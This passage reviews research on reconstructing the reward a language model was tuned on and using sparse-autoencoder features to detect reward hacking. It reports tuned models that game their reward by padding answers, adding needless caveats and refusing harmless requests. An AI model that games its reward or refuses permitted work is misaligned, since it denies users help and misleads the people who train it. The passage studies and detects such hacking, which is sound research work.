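Beigi and colleagues worked with Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and used a neural network in place of the weighted sum. They gave the network five responses to each prompt, one from the tuned model and four from the original, and trained it to identify the one from the tuned model. The unknown terms still cancel with more than two responses, so the network can learn the reward from samples of text alone, without computing $Z(x)$.

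They tuned the model separately on five existing reward models and compared each with its reconstruction. The rank correlations in their table range from 0.81 to 0.89, and only one of the five reaches 0.89, although they claim in the introduction that all of them do. Each reconstruction agreed with the original on 84–88% of pairs. The top tenth of responses under the original and the reconstruction overlapped by 89–93%, which is reassuring because optimisation pushes a model towards high-scoring responses.

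Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. The table compares one of these with models trained by two methods that copy the expert without inferring a separate reward. Imitation trains a model directly on the expert's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the log-ratio formula to train a model on pairs.

| Model | Divergence from expert | Score under true reward | Wins against expert |
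|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

By score, the model trained on the reconstructed reward made up 94% of the distance between the original and the expert. GPT-4, which judged the contests, preferred its answers almost half the time. But its divergence from the expert fell only from 0.046 to 0.024, so about half of the original difference in behaviour remained. Beigi and colleagues call such models functionally indistinguishable from the expert, which is true of the average score and the judge's verdicts and not of the full range of responses. (In an appendix, they give some divergences as ten times larger in the text than in the tables, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

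The next step is to find out what the reconstructed reward responds to. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, splits the reward into parts:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $\omega_i$ is the reward per unit of activity, and $c$ is a constant. This works because the last layer of the reward network is linear. To name a feature, the researchers collected the texts that activated it most and had GPT-4o summarise what those texts had in common.

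To find the features responsible for hacking, they start with a set of responses that they already know to be hacked. For each feature they calculate

$$H_i = \frac{\text{average of } \omega_i f_i \text{ on hacked responses} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of the same quantity on responses in general. They flag a feature if it adds reward on hacked responses and its index is above 2. Suppose a feature for needless caveats adds 0.6 points on hacked responses, and normally adds 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its index is 2.5, so it counts as a hacking feature. A feature for answering the question might add 1.0 on hacked responses and 0.9 normally, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its index is only 0.2, so it stays in the clean part of the reward.

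For a model that padded its answers, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for restating the same point and adding unnecessary caveats. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19, including ones for stock refusals and hedging phrases. The researchers then used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked responses. Each number below is the probability that a detector scores a random hacked response above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

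| Kind of hacking | Training reward | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a flawed reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features did best in all three cases, but they had an advantage because the researchers chose them using labelled examples of the same kind of hacking. Beigi and colleagues say that about 100 to 500 examples are needed and acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. A new kind of hacking would have no examples. The index could also miss a habit that is already widespread. If caveats normally added 0.5 points instead of 0.1, the index for caveats in the example above would drop to 0.5.

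Changing the reward gave stronger evidence that the features matter. When the researchers subtracted the flagged part of the reward and tuned the model again, it refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and 91.2% of harmful ones, up from 89.8%. If the features had merely accompanied the hacking, penalising them would probably not have separated the two kinds of request so well.

### Known rewards and small models

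In all four studies, researchers tuned the expert themselves, using a reward they could inspect. They could therefore measure how closely each inferred reward matched the original, and notice when one that classified well was a poor match. An auditor of someone else's model can't do this without the original reward. The auditor can still retrain a model on the inferred reward, but this shows only whether that reward reproduces the expert's behaviour, and many different rewards can do that.

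The researchers also knew which prompts to use. Patel and colleagues found that every method did worse when few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one, and that giving extra weight to failures could then make the result even worse. An auditor using prompts that provoke insults would not learn whether a company had also tuned the model to recommend its own products. To find such an aim, the auditor would have to suspect it or sample a very wide range of prompts.

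The auditor also needs the right earlier model. If a company tunes a model first on examples of good answers, then on human preferences and then on mathematical problems, the log-ratio between the final and original models combines the effects of all three stages. Separating those effects requires a copy of the model from before each stage, which an outside auditor may not have.

It is also unclear how the results would change with larger models, since the largest in these studies had 8 billion parameters. Patel and colleagues found that their reconstructions improved with model size up to 360 million parameters, then got slightly worse at 410 million. They say that testing models above 70 billion parameters is a necessary next step. Three of the four studies also come from the same group and share several authors, so they are only partly independent of one another.

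The log-ratio derivation treats a response as one choice that ends the episode. In longer tasks, a model may search the web or run code, and its next action depends on results it doesn't control. The auditor then has to account for where each action leads, which requires transition probabilities that aren't needed in the single-step setting.
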